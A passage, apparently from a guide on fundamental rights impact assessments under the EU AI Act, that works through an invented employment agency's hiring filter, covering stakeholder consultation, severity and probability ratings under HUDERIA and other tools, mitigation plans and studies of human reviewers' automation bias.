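| Stakeholder analysis | A list of groups that the system may affect or that may affect it, and whose views matter most | Disabled applicants first, especially women; then carers returning to work, job counsellors and staff |
| Positionality reflection | A note of what the team is likely to miss | All six members have permanent jobs and none has had a long career gap |
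| Engagement objectives | A statement of what the team wants to learn and why | To learn why qualified people look weak on paper, while the purchase is still undecided |
| Engagement method | A format that suits the participants | Interviews, then a workshop with a sign language interpreter |
| Implementation | The engagement itself, with a record | Notes of each concern and the team's response |

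For the first step, the Council of Europe suggests including people who are disproportionately at risk, those who are especially vulnerable to harm, and those with little influence over the system. The software supplier also has a stake in the result but already has plenty of influence.

"Positionality" means the position from which someone sees a problem, including their background, education, income and place in an institution. Team members consider how theirs affects their ability to recognise harm. It is more useful to end this discussion with a list of missing viewpoints and a plan for finding them, since it could easily become an awkward round of personal disclosure. The team can also bring in outside experts, such as a human rights lawyer, but a lawyer will lack the direct experience of someone who fills in the agency's form with a screen reader.

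A team's goals for engagement affect how it interprets criticism. The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025), written with staff of the UK Ministry of Justice, lists building trust and gaining "social license" for the project as a main goal. HUDERIA puts better information first and mentions trust as a side benefit. This order is safer because a team that wants approval may treat an objection as a failure of communication.

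HUDERIA also offers five criteria for good engagement. They closely resemble the process criteria in the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Key principles for human rights impact assessment of digital business activities*, which come from guidance first published in 2020.

- **Engagement:** affected people take part in the relevant stages of the assessment. The agency should go back to its interviewees when it plans safeguards.
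- **Equality and non-discrimination:** the process includes people at risk of marginalisation and takes account of gender.
- **Empowerment:** participants get the support they need to contribute. At the agency, this means accessible documents and a plain explanation of what the filter does.
- **Transparency:** the team shares understandable information at regular intervals and makes its findings public.
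- **Accountability:** a particular person or unit is responsible for carrying out and following up the safeguards.

In April 2026, HUDERIA still lacked its detailed resources, which were to include questions for judging whose views matter most and examples of methods. The CDNET, the Council of Europe committee responsible for them, discussed a draft that month. According to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026), some members wanted more on what distinguishes AI from other technologies. There were also calls to pay more attention to people whom a system affects indirectly, and to use participants' feedback at every stage. The Council of Europe reports that the CDNET adopted the engagement component at its meeting of 21–23 October 2026, about ten weeks before the deadline in its terms of reference.

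### Choosing a method

The costs in this table are the employment agency's own invented estimates.

| Method | Cost | Whom it reaches | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve interviews | 50 staff hours and €600 in payments | Individuals, including people who would not speak in a group | The list of harms and the explanation of how they happen |
| Two workshops of ten people | 80 staff hours and €4,000 | People who can attend at a fixed time | The application form and the safeguards |
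| Panel of eight, meeting quarterly | 150 staff hours and €5,000 a year | A few people who come to know the system well | Monitoring and later updates |
| Meetings with representative bodies | 20 staff hours | Organisations that know many people's cases | The choice of questions, and possibly the decision to buy |
| Online survey of all applicants | 40 staff hours | Many people, but few with poor internet access | The estimate of how common a known problem is |

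A survey would be a poor start because the agency does not yet know what to ask. Interviews can uncover a problem that nobody on the team had thought of, and a survey can later show how many applicants have it. Representative bodies are the easiest place to learn about such problems. ECNL says, for example, that migrant organisations could warn a welfare office that language barriers, mismatched documents or informal housing will make its fraud detection system flag innocent people. But a national disability organisation may know little about disabled people who have never joined such a group.

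The timing of participation probably matters more than its format. ECNL lists opportunities for people to take part before the assessment, during it, when the team designs safeguards, and after the system is in use. Once an agency has signed the contract for a system, a workshop can probably change little beyond details such as the wording of rejection letters.

Applicants declared their disabilities on a separate form, which the agency might not be allowed to use to choose whom to contact. It could instead invite all 3,000 people whom the filter would have rejected and let them mention a disability if they wish. Some will worry that criticism could hurt their next application, so someone outside the agency should conduct the interviews and remove the names.

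### What applicants know that the data do not show

Suppose one interviewee worked twelve hours a week in a library for two years because she was too ill to work full time. The agency's form accepts only jobs of at least twenty hours a week, so her application shows a two-year gap. Another interviewee spent eighteen months in treatment and has since recovered. In the trial, the filter rejected a third interviewee's application from last year, when staff still read every application. That application had got him a contract with the agency, which he finished without difficulty.

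The team suspected from the start that career gaps counted against applicants. After the interviews, it goes back to the trial results and separates applicants with a gap of more than a year from the rest.

| Applicants | Rejected, with a gap | Rejected, without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Declared a disability | 420 of 600 (70%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Did not declare a disability | 980 of 1,400 (70%) | 1,480 of 7,400 (20%) |

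Among applicants with a gap, the filter rejected those with a declared disability at the same rate as the others. The same was true among applicants without a gap. The overall rejection rates differ (45% against 28%) because half of the applicants with a declared disability have a gap, compared with 16% of the others. Gaps could also explain why disabled women did worse than disabled men, if 70% of the women and 30% of the men have one. The table does not prove that the model penalises the gap itself, because something associated with gaps, such as older qualifications, could have the same effect.

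An analyst could have produced this table without speaking to anyone, but would have treated every gap as a fact about the applicant. The library assistant's gap exists only because the form gave her no way to enter her job. Correcting the model but not the form would still leave her work unrecorded.

A disability organisation might add that many people do not declare a disability to an employer because they expect worse treatment. The agency's figure of 1,200 disabled applicants would then be too low. If another 400 had not declared a disability and the filter rejected them at the same 45% rate, it would have turned away 720 disabled people, not 540. The data also exclude people who did not apply because they had heard that software would read the form.

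### Two cases with different results

Engagement changed the design of an algorithm at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build models of how the charity should weigh considerations such as need and travel distance, and the algorithm combined these models through a voting method. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, reports that this made food distribution fairer and exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. This was a design project rather than a formal impact assessment, and its participants had far more power than people usually get in a consultation.

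Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and tested it for bias. The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits. The council opposed the system, but the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023, according to a 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city abandoned the model only after the pilot showed that some groups were still more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

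The difference probably lies in what each group could decide. In Pittsburgh, participants worked on how to share out food, and the charity could accommodate their answers. Amsterdam's council objected to the project itself, and a team that has already chosen to build a system can do little with that objection unless stopping is a real option.

### What the law requires

Article 27 of the AI Act does not require deployers to consult anyone. Recital 96, in the Act's non-binding introduction, says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, particularly in the public sector.

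The GDPR goes further. Under Article 35(9), an organisation carrying out a data protection impact assessment must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". The agency will usually need such an assessment, so it should at least be ready to give a reason if it consults nobody. Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is stronger still. It requires states to consult disabled people closely, through their representative organisations, in decisions on issues that concern them. This duty arguably covers a public agency's decision to let software filter disabled people's job applications.

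IA Ciudadana, a Spanish coalition of 17 organisations, wants participation to become a normal part of the FRIA. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, set out proposals developed with the coalition:

- Affected groups and experts on the subject and on fundamental rights should discuss the system with the deployer, which should not rely only on a closed questionnaire.
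- The deployer should address the concerns they raise and give reasons for its decisions.
- Halting or refusing deployment should always remain possible, for example if the deployer cannot justify an interference with rights as proportionate.
- The deployer should document the discussions well enough for others to review them, and people should have a way to challenge the result.
- Public participation should have its own funding.

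Their report also describes RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The authorities use the results in decisions on temporary release and parole, but they did not tell prisoners how the assessment worked or what consequences it could have. Prisoners could not have commented on the system without that information, so a right to be consulted is of little use unless people also have a right to be informed.

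ECNL likewise calls a FRIA meaningful only if affected people or their representatives had a say and influenced the deployer's decisions. It advises civil society groups to demand consultation, arguing that a deployer cannot otherwise assess all the potential impacts accurately. Groups can base this argument on the existing text, since Article 27 already requires deployers to identify specific risks to specific groups. To judge whether a consultation was token, ECNL looks at whether the assessment explains what the deployer did with the comments.

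### Objections to consultation

Cost is the most common objection, and Russo Botero and Scott accept that participation needs extra money. For the employment agency, twelve interviews and a meeting with a disability organisation would take about 70 staff hours. That is modest for a system that assesses 10,000 people a year, but it could be too much for a small charity with a low-risk chatbot. Organisations can save money by asking people who already have the knowledge. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, argued that early advice from fundamental rights bodies could make the Commission's FRIA template more cost-effective to develop.

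Consultation need not expose trade secrets, though suppliers may object that it would. Applicants can explain what a career gap means without seeing the source code. They need to know what information the filter uses and what happens to people it rejects. A supplier that will not allow even this disclosure is a risky choice for a public body. Police and border agencies have a better case for secrecy, because details of a detection system could help people evade it, but they could still consult lawyers, equality bodies or former detainees under a duty of confidentiality.

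Small organisations that receive the same request from every public body can suffer from consultation fatigue. Agencies that use the same filter could hold one joint consultation and pay the participants. They should also tell participants what happened to their answers, since people who never find out have little reason to answer again.

Finally, the people who take part may not be typical. Twelve volunteers cannot show how many applicants have a problem, and the angriest applicants may be the most likely to reply. The team therefore has good reason not to treat interviews as a vote, but less reason to ignore them, because one applicant's report that a form rejects part-time work is enough to make the team check the form.

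These objections are better reasons for flexibility about how deployers consult people than for leaving consultation out of the law. Deployers could satisfy a law that only required consultation by holding one badly attended meeting, and Amsterdam's experience suggests that even a serious consultation may not change a decision. A better rule would require deployers to record whom they consulted, what those people objected to and what changed as a result, or to explain why they consulted nobody. Under this rule, the agency would have to record why it kept a twenty-hour minimum on its form after an applicant had explained how it affected her.

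## Rating severity and probability

After the interviews, the employment agency's team knows about more harms than it can deal with at once, so it has to judge which are worst and which are most likely. HUDERIA puts this work in its third element, the risk and impact assessment, although the team has already made a rough estimate for triage. The team works out how each harm could come about and then rates it separately for each group. Losing a three-month contract might mean a student has to give up a holiday, but it could push someone who has been out of work for two years into debt.

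### The four variables

The Council of Europe rates the severity of a harm by its scale, scope and reversibility. It rates probability separately, so an unlikely harm can still be rated severe.

| Variable | Meaning | What the team considers |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm would be | Who could suffer it more acutely than others, and why? Who could face the gravest form of it? |
| Scope | How many people it would reach, and for how long | Is any group more exposed? Do the effects build up over time, or together with other systems? Could they reinforce an old injustice? |
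| Reversibility | How far people could return to their earlier position | How much effort would that take, given people's age, place in society and circumstances? |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | What do data, judgement and knowledge of the context suggest? |

*Exposure* in HUDERIA means the share of a group's members that a system harms. People on low incomes, for example, may have high exposure to a model that allocates public benefits. Exposure matters for small groups. In the agency's trial, disabled people were a minority of the applicants the filter rejected, but it rejected a much larger share of them than of other applicants.

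The guidance on probability is less clear because it ties the level of probability to the kind, quantity and quality of information indicating that the harm will occur. This confuses how likely a harm is with how much the team knows about it. A harm that nobody has looked for may still be common. The team should record both, for example as "likely, with good evidence from 10,000 applications" or "unlikely, but nobody has checked".

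### Rating the agency's filter

In the trial, the filter rejected 45% of applicants with a disability (540 of 1,200) and 28% of the others. The team can compare these rates in several ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of pass rates | 55% ÷ 72% | 0.76 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 45% ÷ 28% | 1.6 |
| Extra rejections of disabled applicants | 540 − (28% of 1,200) | About 205 |

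Disabled applicants pass the filter at 76% of the rate of other applicants and are rejected 1.6 times as often. A supplier would probably prefer to report the first figure, and a disability organisation the second. An old American rule of thumb for hiring tests treats a ratio of pass rates below 0.8 as a warning sign, but it concerns race, ethnicity and sex, and has no legal force in Europe.

Chance does not plausibly explain the 17-percentage-point gap between the two groups' rejection rates. If the filter treated both groups alike, the rates would differ by less than three percentage points in about 95 of 100 trials of this size.

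205 is the most useful figure for rating scope because it is a number of people. But it is not the number of disabled people whom the filter wrongly rejects, because some of the 205 may lack a necessary qualification and some of the other 335 may be well qualified.

The team rates the harm to disabled applicants from 1 to 4 on each variable, where 4 is the worst. It gives scale a 3 because these applicants lose paid work they already find hard to get. Scope gets a 2 because the harm reaches a few hundred people a year in one region, though they are a large share of their group. Reversibility also gets a 2 because rejected applicants can apply again, but with a longer career gap. The team gives probability a 3 because the disparity between disabled and other applicants is well established, but nobody knows yet how many of the rejected applicants could have done the job.

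HUDERIA lets the team choose how to turn the ratings into a result. The team may combine them in a formula, look them up in a matrix, apply written rules or describe the result in words. Three published tools do this in quite different ways.

### The Turing Institute's risk index

The Turing Institute's 2021 proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, had a formula for the preliminary analysis of each possible harm:

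*Risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood*

| Component | Scores, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Gravity | Moderate or minor 1; serious 2; critical 3; catastrophic 4 |
| People affected | Up to 10,000 0.5; up to 100,000 1; up to 1 million 1.5; more than 1 million 2 |
| Likelihood | Unlikely 1; possible 2; likely 3; very likely 4 |

The total runs from 2.5 to 10. A result of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. The highest result for any one harm determines how much consultation and risk management the project needs, so mild harms do not offset a grave one.

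Gravity refers to the worst harm that could reasonably happen, in line with the precautionary principle. The designers did not score reversibility separately but left it to a later stage, when affected people would take part. However, the definitions of gravity already distinguish temporary harm from enduring and irreversible harm.

For the employment agency, discrimination would probably count as critical (3), as it does in the proposal's worked example. The number of people affected includes everyone affected over time and will exceed 10,000 by the second year (1). If the team rates the harm as likely (3), the index is 7, or high, and if it chooses very likely, the index is 8, or very high.

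Some combinations produce scores that are hard to defend. A minor harm that is very likely to reach more than a million people scores 7, which is high, while an unlikely catastrophic harm, such as loss of life, that could reach up to 10,000 people scores 5.5, which is only moderate. The designers partly guarded against this by telling teams to confirm with experts and stakeholders that the catastrophic harm really is unlikely.

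The index is also easy to misread. In the proposal's own explanation, a serious harm that is likely to affect up to 10,000 people is a high risk, but the formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

### Mantelero's matrices

Mantelero's model, described in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, uses labels such as "low" and "high" in place of numbers and combines them in pairs:

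1. Probability and exposure give the likelihood of harm. Exposure here concerns how many people the harm could reach, which HUDERIA counts under severity.
2. Gravity and effort give its severity. Gravity includes the effects on particular groups and on people who are vulnerable or dependent. Effort means how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.
3. Likelihood and severity give a risk level for the right in question.

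The assessor repeats this for every right and can plot the results on a radial graph, with one spoke per right. A matrix for the third step, filled with invented entries, could look like this:

| Severity | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| High | Medium | High | High | Very high |
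| Very high | High | High | Very high | Very high |

A matrix doesn't require treating "high" as a quantity, and its designer can ensure that a very severe harm never gets a low rating. But the designer has to choose a rating for every box, and those choices can change the result. Suppose the agency's team rates the gravity of the harm to disabled applicants as high, the effort to reverse it as medium, and its likelihood as high. The risk is high if the second matrix combines high gravity and medium effort into high severity, but medium if it combines them into medium severity.

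### Canada's points system

Canada's questionnaire scores the system as a whole. A department can use the score to decide how closely to control the system, but not which harm to tackle first. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat groups the risk questions into six areas with a combined maximum of 169 points: project (22), system (17), algorithm (15), decision (8), impact (52) and data (55). The system's score as a percentage of that maximum determines its impact level.

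| Level | Share of maximum score | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to none |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate |
| III | 51–75% | High |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high |

A department can earn up to 77 points for safeguards, which are counted separately: 10 for consultation and 67 for other measures. If it earns at least 80% of these points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. Below 80%, it gets no deduction.

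Suppose the employment agency used this questionnaire and its filter scored 90 points for risk, or 53%, which is Level III. If the agency scored 61 points for safeguards, just over 79%, the filter would stay at Level III. A 62nd point would take the agency past the 80% mark, which would lower the risk score to 76.5, or 45%, and move the filter to Level II. That one point could therefore mean less outside review and less human involvement in decisions.

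The deduction makes no difference to many low-scoring systems. Under an older version of the questionnaire, a machine learning system for managing a claims workload scored 30 for risk and 29 for safeguards, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. It received no deduction but was still rated Level I, which required neither peer review nor public notice.

The Canadian method also lets low scores in one area offset high scores in another. A system with the worst possible answers to all 20 questions about impact, and no points elsewhere, would score 52 out of 169 (31%), which counts as "moderate impact". A real system is unlikely to score zero on everything else, but the example shows how much the total can understate the harm to people.

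### One set of ratings, two results

The rule for combining ratings can matter as much as the ratings themselves. The agency's team rated severity at 3, 2 and 2, and probability at 3. If it averages the three severity ratings and multiplies by probability, the score is 2⅓ × 3 = 7. If it uses the highest severity rating instead, the score is 3 × 3 = 9. If the agency requires board approval for any system that scores 8 or more, the filter would need approval only under the second rule, even though the people harmed and the evidence are the same.

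The main objection to averaging is that it hides grave harm to a few people. A harm rated 4 for scale, 1 for scope and 1 for reversibility averages 2, the same as a harm rated 2 on all three. A sample rights matrix published by MediaLaws (2025), apparently for a loan system, has a similar case. It rates human dignity 10 for intensity and 2 for remediation effort, with a resulting severity of 6. These figures fit a plain average, so a very intense harm gets a much lower severity score because it is easy to put right.

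Taking the highest rating solves this but can overrate minor harms that affect many people. If a system slightly delays letters to several million people, the delay could be rated 4 on scope alone, and it would then count as being as severe as a death.

A better rule starts from scale, and scope and reversibility can raise the result but never lower it. The team could add a level if a harm is irreversible or a large share of a vulnerable group is exposed to it. The delayed letters would then start at 1 and rise to 2 at most, while a grave harm to three people would start at 4 and stay there. The agency's filter would start at 3 and might reach 4 because disabled applicants are exposed to it.

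The team should write down its chosen rule before it rates anything. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the interpretation of risk that gives their system a low rating. A public agency in a hurry has a similar incentive. HUDERIA makes this easy because it lets teams choose their method. A team that dislikes a score of 9 can switch to averages and still follow the guidance.

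### Ranks that look like quantities

A rating of 4 is worse than a rating of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Such ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. Multiplying them can therefore produce a ranking that depends on which numbers were chosen as labels.

If one harm has severity 4 and probability 1, and another has severity 2 and probability 3, multiplying the two ratings gives 4 and 6, so the less severe harm ranks first. But if each level of severity is three times as bad as the one below, the team could just as well label the levels 1, 3, 9 and 27. The products are then 27 and 9, and the order reverses even though neither harm has changed.

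The Turing Institute's designers added the scores together partly because they assumed that each level is roughly a fixed multiple of the one below, as on an earthquake scale. On such a scale, adding the levels has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities.

The assumption is only partly true. In the proposal, a "likely" harm is one that will probably happen, so its probability is already above one half, and a "very likely" harm cannot be even twice as probable. The formula also contains a moral judgement that few users would notice. Each band for the number of people is ten times as large as the one before but adds only half a point, while each level of gravity adds a whole point. One step in gravity therefore counts as much as a hundredfold increase in the number of victims. This weighting may be reasonable, but a team should know that it is adopting it.

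Despite this objection, ordinal ratings can be useful because a team mostly needs an order of priority, and the ratings can supply a rough one. The team can test that order by using a different rule for combining the ratings or by changing the labels. If the same two harms rank highest each time, the choice of arithmetic hardly matters. If the order changes, the team has to debate the harms themselves, which it should do in any case.

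### Rights without a common unit

It is hard to say how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one breach of medical confidentiality. Money is the usual unit for such comparisons, and courts sometimes put a price on a violation. In *Bindl*, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully sending his personal data abroad. But Gasiola and colleagues point out that money makes little sense as a measure of harm to freedom of expression, democracy or the rule of law. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

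Some critics object to measuring rights at all. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, reply that assessors can and should measure interferences with rights, because most EU duties to assess risks to rights are meaningless without usable criteria for severity. Case law gives this view some support, since courts have to judge how serious an interference is to decide whether it is proportionate.

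Malgieri and Santos criticise existing tools for using vague or circular terms such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude". The Turing Institute's definition of "critical harm", for instance, begins with "critical prejudices or impairments". It also refers to significant and enduring damage to dignity or autonomy, which helps, but two assessors could still disagree about whether a lost contract qualifies. Malgieri and Santos would replace the general label with several parameters, covering both objective effects and how people experience the interference, for individuals, groups and society.

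Comparing harms to the same right is easier than comparing harms to different rights. Gasiola and colleagues argue that assessors can still rank interferences by degree, much as courts do when they decide that data protection outweighs a business interest in a particular case. The agency can therefore compare the harm to disabled applicants with the harm to carers without converting either into a privacy score. If it must choose between rights, such as when the supplier can make only one change before launch, it should explain the choice in words, because a total score would hide it.

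*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) connects such ratings to the law through a two-step method. Assessors estimate the risk from likelihood and severity, then weigh it against the benefits, and may accept a risky system if its benefits clearly outweigh the harm. This is useful because it stops a team from treating the score as the decision, but the team should still apply the full proportionality test, including the search for less harmful alternatives. Gasiola and colleagues add that no benefit can compensate for an interference with the core of a right.

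### Probabilities that are partly guesses

A probability means little until the team has specified which event it refers to. If a filter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously harming any given applicant, a supplier could truthfully call that harm very unlikely. But among 10,000 applicants a year, the chance that at least one is seriously harmed is about 63%.

The agency's case has the same ambiguity. The gap in the trial amounts to about 17 extra rejections for every 100 disabled applicants. The team might call that harm "possible" for any one applicant, but it is practically certain that the filter will reject some disabled people this year because of the gap. The rating of 3 is a compromise between these two interpretations, which a reader of the assessment could not tell. Gasiola and colleagues recommend giving estimates under several interpretations. Two would be enough here, one for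 an individual applicant and one for disabled applicants as a group.

If nobody has observed a harm, some statisticians would put its probability at zero, while others would start from a prior estimate above zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the first approach by collecting as little data as possible.

The agency could estimate how many qualified people it wrongly rejects by checking a random sample of 300 rejected applications, though the estimate would have a margin of error. If staff find 60 qualified people in the sample, the plausible range is roughly 470 to 730 wrongful rejections a year, and a cautious team would plan for the upper figure. If staff find none, the true number could still be as high as about 30, because a sample of 300 can miss something that happens once in a hundred cases.

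Assessors can use a sample to estimate the probability of frequent harms, but not how often a rejection leads to a suicide or how likely a future government is to misuse the applicants' records. For such cases, Gasiola and colleagues suggest a *severity-first* approach, in which assessors rate severity and then estimate probability only for harms above a certain level. They also find this approach implicit in the AI Act. Multiplying severity by probability can make a catastrophic but improbable harm look minor, whereas rating severity first at least ensures that someone examines it.

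The Turing Institute's proposal also followed the UN's guidance in its main assessment, after the preliminary index, by giving probability no role or only a secondary one. HUDERIA, by contrast, lets teams set priorities by severity and probability together. Putting severity first seems safer, since severity is usually easier to judge than the probability of something that has never happened. But it means extra work on unlikely harms, so a small organisation should set a fairly high severity threshold.

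### When raters disagree

Two careful people can rate the same harm differently. Recent studies from related fields suggest that how much raters disagree depends heavily on what they have to judge.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated responses from mental health chatbots. Real differences between the responses accounted for only about 19% of the variation in severity ratings and 16% of the variation in likelihood ratings. The rest came from disagreement between the experts and from measurement error. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and they disagreed systematically because they had different views about what such a chatbot should do. Averaging their ratings made the results more stable but would not have settled that question.

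Agreement was much higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments. After practising on two examples, eight people answered 21 detailed questions about each threat. A formula derived the severity level from their answers, and this level matched the original assessor's in 111 of 120 ratings.

Narrow questions probably explain part of the difference, though people may also agree more easily on technical threats than on harm to a distressed person. Agreement does not prove that the formula is right, because eight people who apply the same poor weights will all reach the same poor result.

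*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) falls in between. Two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores in 60% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. With only four levels, a one-level difference can matter a great deal. If the employment agency's team had rated scale at 2 instead of 3, taking the highest severity rating would have produced a score of 6 instead of 9, which is below the threshold of 8.

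The assessors in that study disagreed mostly when they could find no direct evidence of a safeguard described in the documents. They settled doubtful cases by giving the lower score for strength. The agency could treat its supplier's assurance that the training data are representative the same way, giving it no credit until the supplier provides figures.

The team can reduce disagreement by deciding in advance what each number means. When rating scale, a 2 might mean losing income that a person can soon replace, a 3 losing income that they cannot, and a 4 losing their home or health. Members should then rate each harm independently before they compare answers, so that the head of recruitment does not influence the other ratings.

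Some disagreement will remain. Suppose the recruiter on the team rates scale at 2 and a disabled adviser rates it at 4. Recording an average of 3 would wrongly suggest that they agree. If they disagree about facts, such as how long rejected applicants stay out of work, the team can look for data. If they agree on the facts but differ on how much a lost chance of work matters, the record should include both ratings and the reasons for them, so that whoever decides on the filter knows about the dispute.

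## Choosing safeguards and deciding whether to deploy

After rating the harms, the employment agency's team has to decide what to do about each one and whether to use the filter at all. It should keep both decisions open. Changes may make an unacceptable filter acceptable, but a team can also keep adding safeguards to a system it should drop.

### The mitigation hierarchy

The Council of Europe ranks the possible responses to a harm in four levels, from most to least preferred: avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate.

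An organisation *avoids* a harm by changing the system, or how it plans to use it, so that the harm does not occur. The agency could have staff read every application and use software only to spot missing documents, so nobody would miss out on a job because of a low score.

*Mitigating* a harm means reducing it. If the supplier stops the model from using career gaps, the filter will probably still reject some qualified disabled people, but fewer than before.

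To *restore* means to return people to their earlier position or an equivalent one. If the agency finds that the filter wrongly rejected a welder, it can reinstate her application while the job is still open.

To *compensate* is to make up for a loss, with money or in some other form, when the other responses are impossible or would not work. Once a three-month contract has ended, the agency cannot give it to the welder, but it can pay her for the lost wages. The money that the Dutch education minister set aside for students after the DUO scandal is also compensation.

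Before a system is in use, it has not harmed anyone, so the choice is mainly between avoiding and mitigating harm. After deployment, all four levels may apply at once. An agency that finds a fault in a filter already in use has to correct it and also help the people it has rejected. The agency needs to prepare for this, because if it deletes rejected applications after a month and finds the fault in the third month, it will not know whom to contact.

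### What removing career gaps achieves

The supplier confirms that the model counts career gaps against applicants and agrees to remove that input. The agency then runs the new version on the same 10,000 applications.

| Measure | With career gaps | Without career gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled applicants rejected | 540 of 1,200 (45%) | 384 of 1,200 (32%) |
| Other applicants rejected | 28% | 28% |
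| Extra rejections of disabled applicants | About 205 | About 49 |
| Ratio of pass rates | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The change removes about three-quarters of the extra rejections. The rejection rate for other applicants stays the same, although the filter now rejects some different people.

The ratio of 0.94 is well above the American warning level of 0.8, but this may not be enough for a supplier to claim that the system is fair. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, caution that this rule of thumb may not suit the EU. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the people overseeing a system must apply EU non-discrimination law, whatever statistical measure of fairness the provider has chosen. That law depends heavily on context, so the agency still has to explain why the remaining criteria matter for the job. The remaining gap of four percentage points is also larger than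 chance would normally produce in a trial of this size, so another input, such as the date of someone's last qualification, may be a proxy for disability.

Jobindex, the Danish job portal that Kaya and Bogers studied, had a similar problem. In 2021 it stopped asking new jobseekers for their gender and hid names and photos from recruiters. Its recommendation software still listed women less often than men, possibly because it had learned from choices that recruiters made when they could see names and photos. Many records lacked gender, so the researchers had to infer it from first names to measure the difference. The employment agency should therefore withhold disability data from the filter but keep it to check the results.

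Removing inputs can also make a model less accurate. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, a hiring model's accuracy fell from 91.3% with gender and nationality to 84.5% without them, or about seven more mistakes per 100 applicants. The agency should check how many qualified people the new version rejects in total, since a filter can narrow the gap between two groups by treating both badly.

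### A plan that someone can check

HUDERIA's mitigation plan describes the measures and who is responsible for them. The Council of Europe's sample table has columns for the area of concern, the impact, its rating and the response, but none for a deadline or a test. ECNL looks for a deadline, a test and the resources for each measure in a strong fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It considers general promises of training, or reliance on the provider's assurances, signs of a weak one. The agency's plan therefore has more columns than the sample.

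| Impact | Measure | Person responsible | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter rejects disabled applicants more often | Remove career gaps as an input | Head of recruitment, with the supplier | Before signing the contract | Rejection rates differ by less than three percentage points |
| The form leaves out part-time jobs | Accept jobs of any length and hours | Manager of the website | Before the next vacancy | Ten people with part-time jobs can enter them all |
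| Nobody reads rejected applications | Staff review each one before the letter goes out | Deputy head of recruitment | First day of use | Reviewers rescue at least 18 of 20 test applications |
| Applicants cannot challenge a rejection | Give reasons and a way to complain | Legal officer | First day of use | Test readers can explain the reason and how to object |

The team should set each pass mark before it sees the results. The first measure fails its test, because the gap is still four points. Without a pass mark, a fall from 45% to 32% would have looked like success. The head of recruitment now has to get the supplier to look for other proxies, or show that the job requires whatever is causing the difference.

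The Council of Europe also recommends working out how the harms are connected. For example, the library assistant whose part-time job did not fit on the form needs both the corrected model and the new form.

### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

The third measure in the plan depends on staff noticing when the filter is wrong. It also has a legal purpose, because the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A token review does not avoid this restriction. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) explains that regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

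Experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers will correct a biased system. Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and showed each 12 pairs of applicants. Some participants chose without AI. Others saw advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, but they were as likely to follow its advice as participants with the fair model were to follow theirs. Participants without AI tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory model tended to favour men.

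Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An agency whose reviewers often overrule a model could therefore wrongly conclude that they are correcting its bias.

The effect was much stronger in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI recommendations and had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. With neutral recommendations or none, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job by up to 13%, but this would leave much of a strong bias in place.

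*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial tasks like these. Kaya and Bogers have more encouraging evidence from real recruiters at Jobindex, who looked for candidates for 58,765 vacancies between 2023 and 2025. The table compares the rates at which women and men were selected, where 1 means equal rates.

| Group of candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
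|---|---|
| Top of the software's list | 0.70 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
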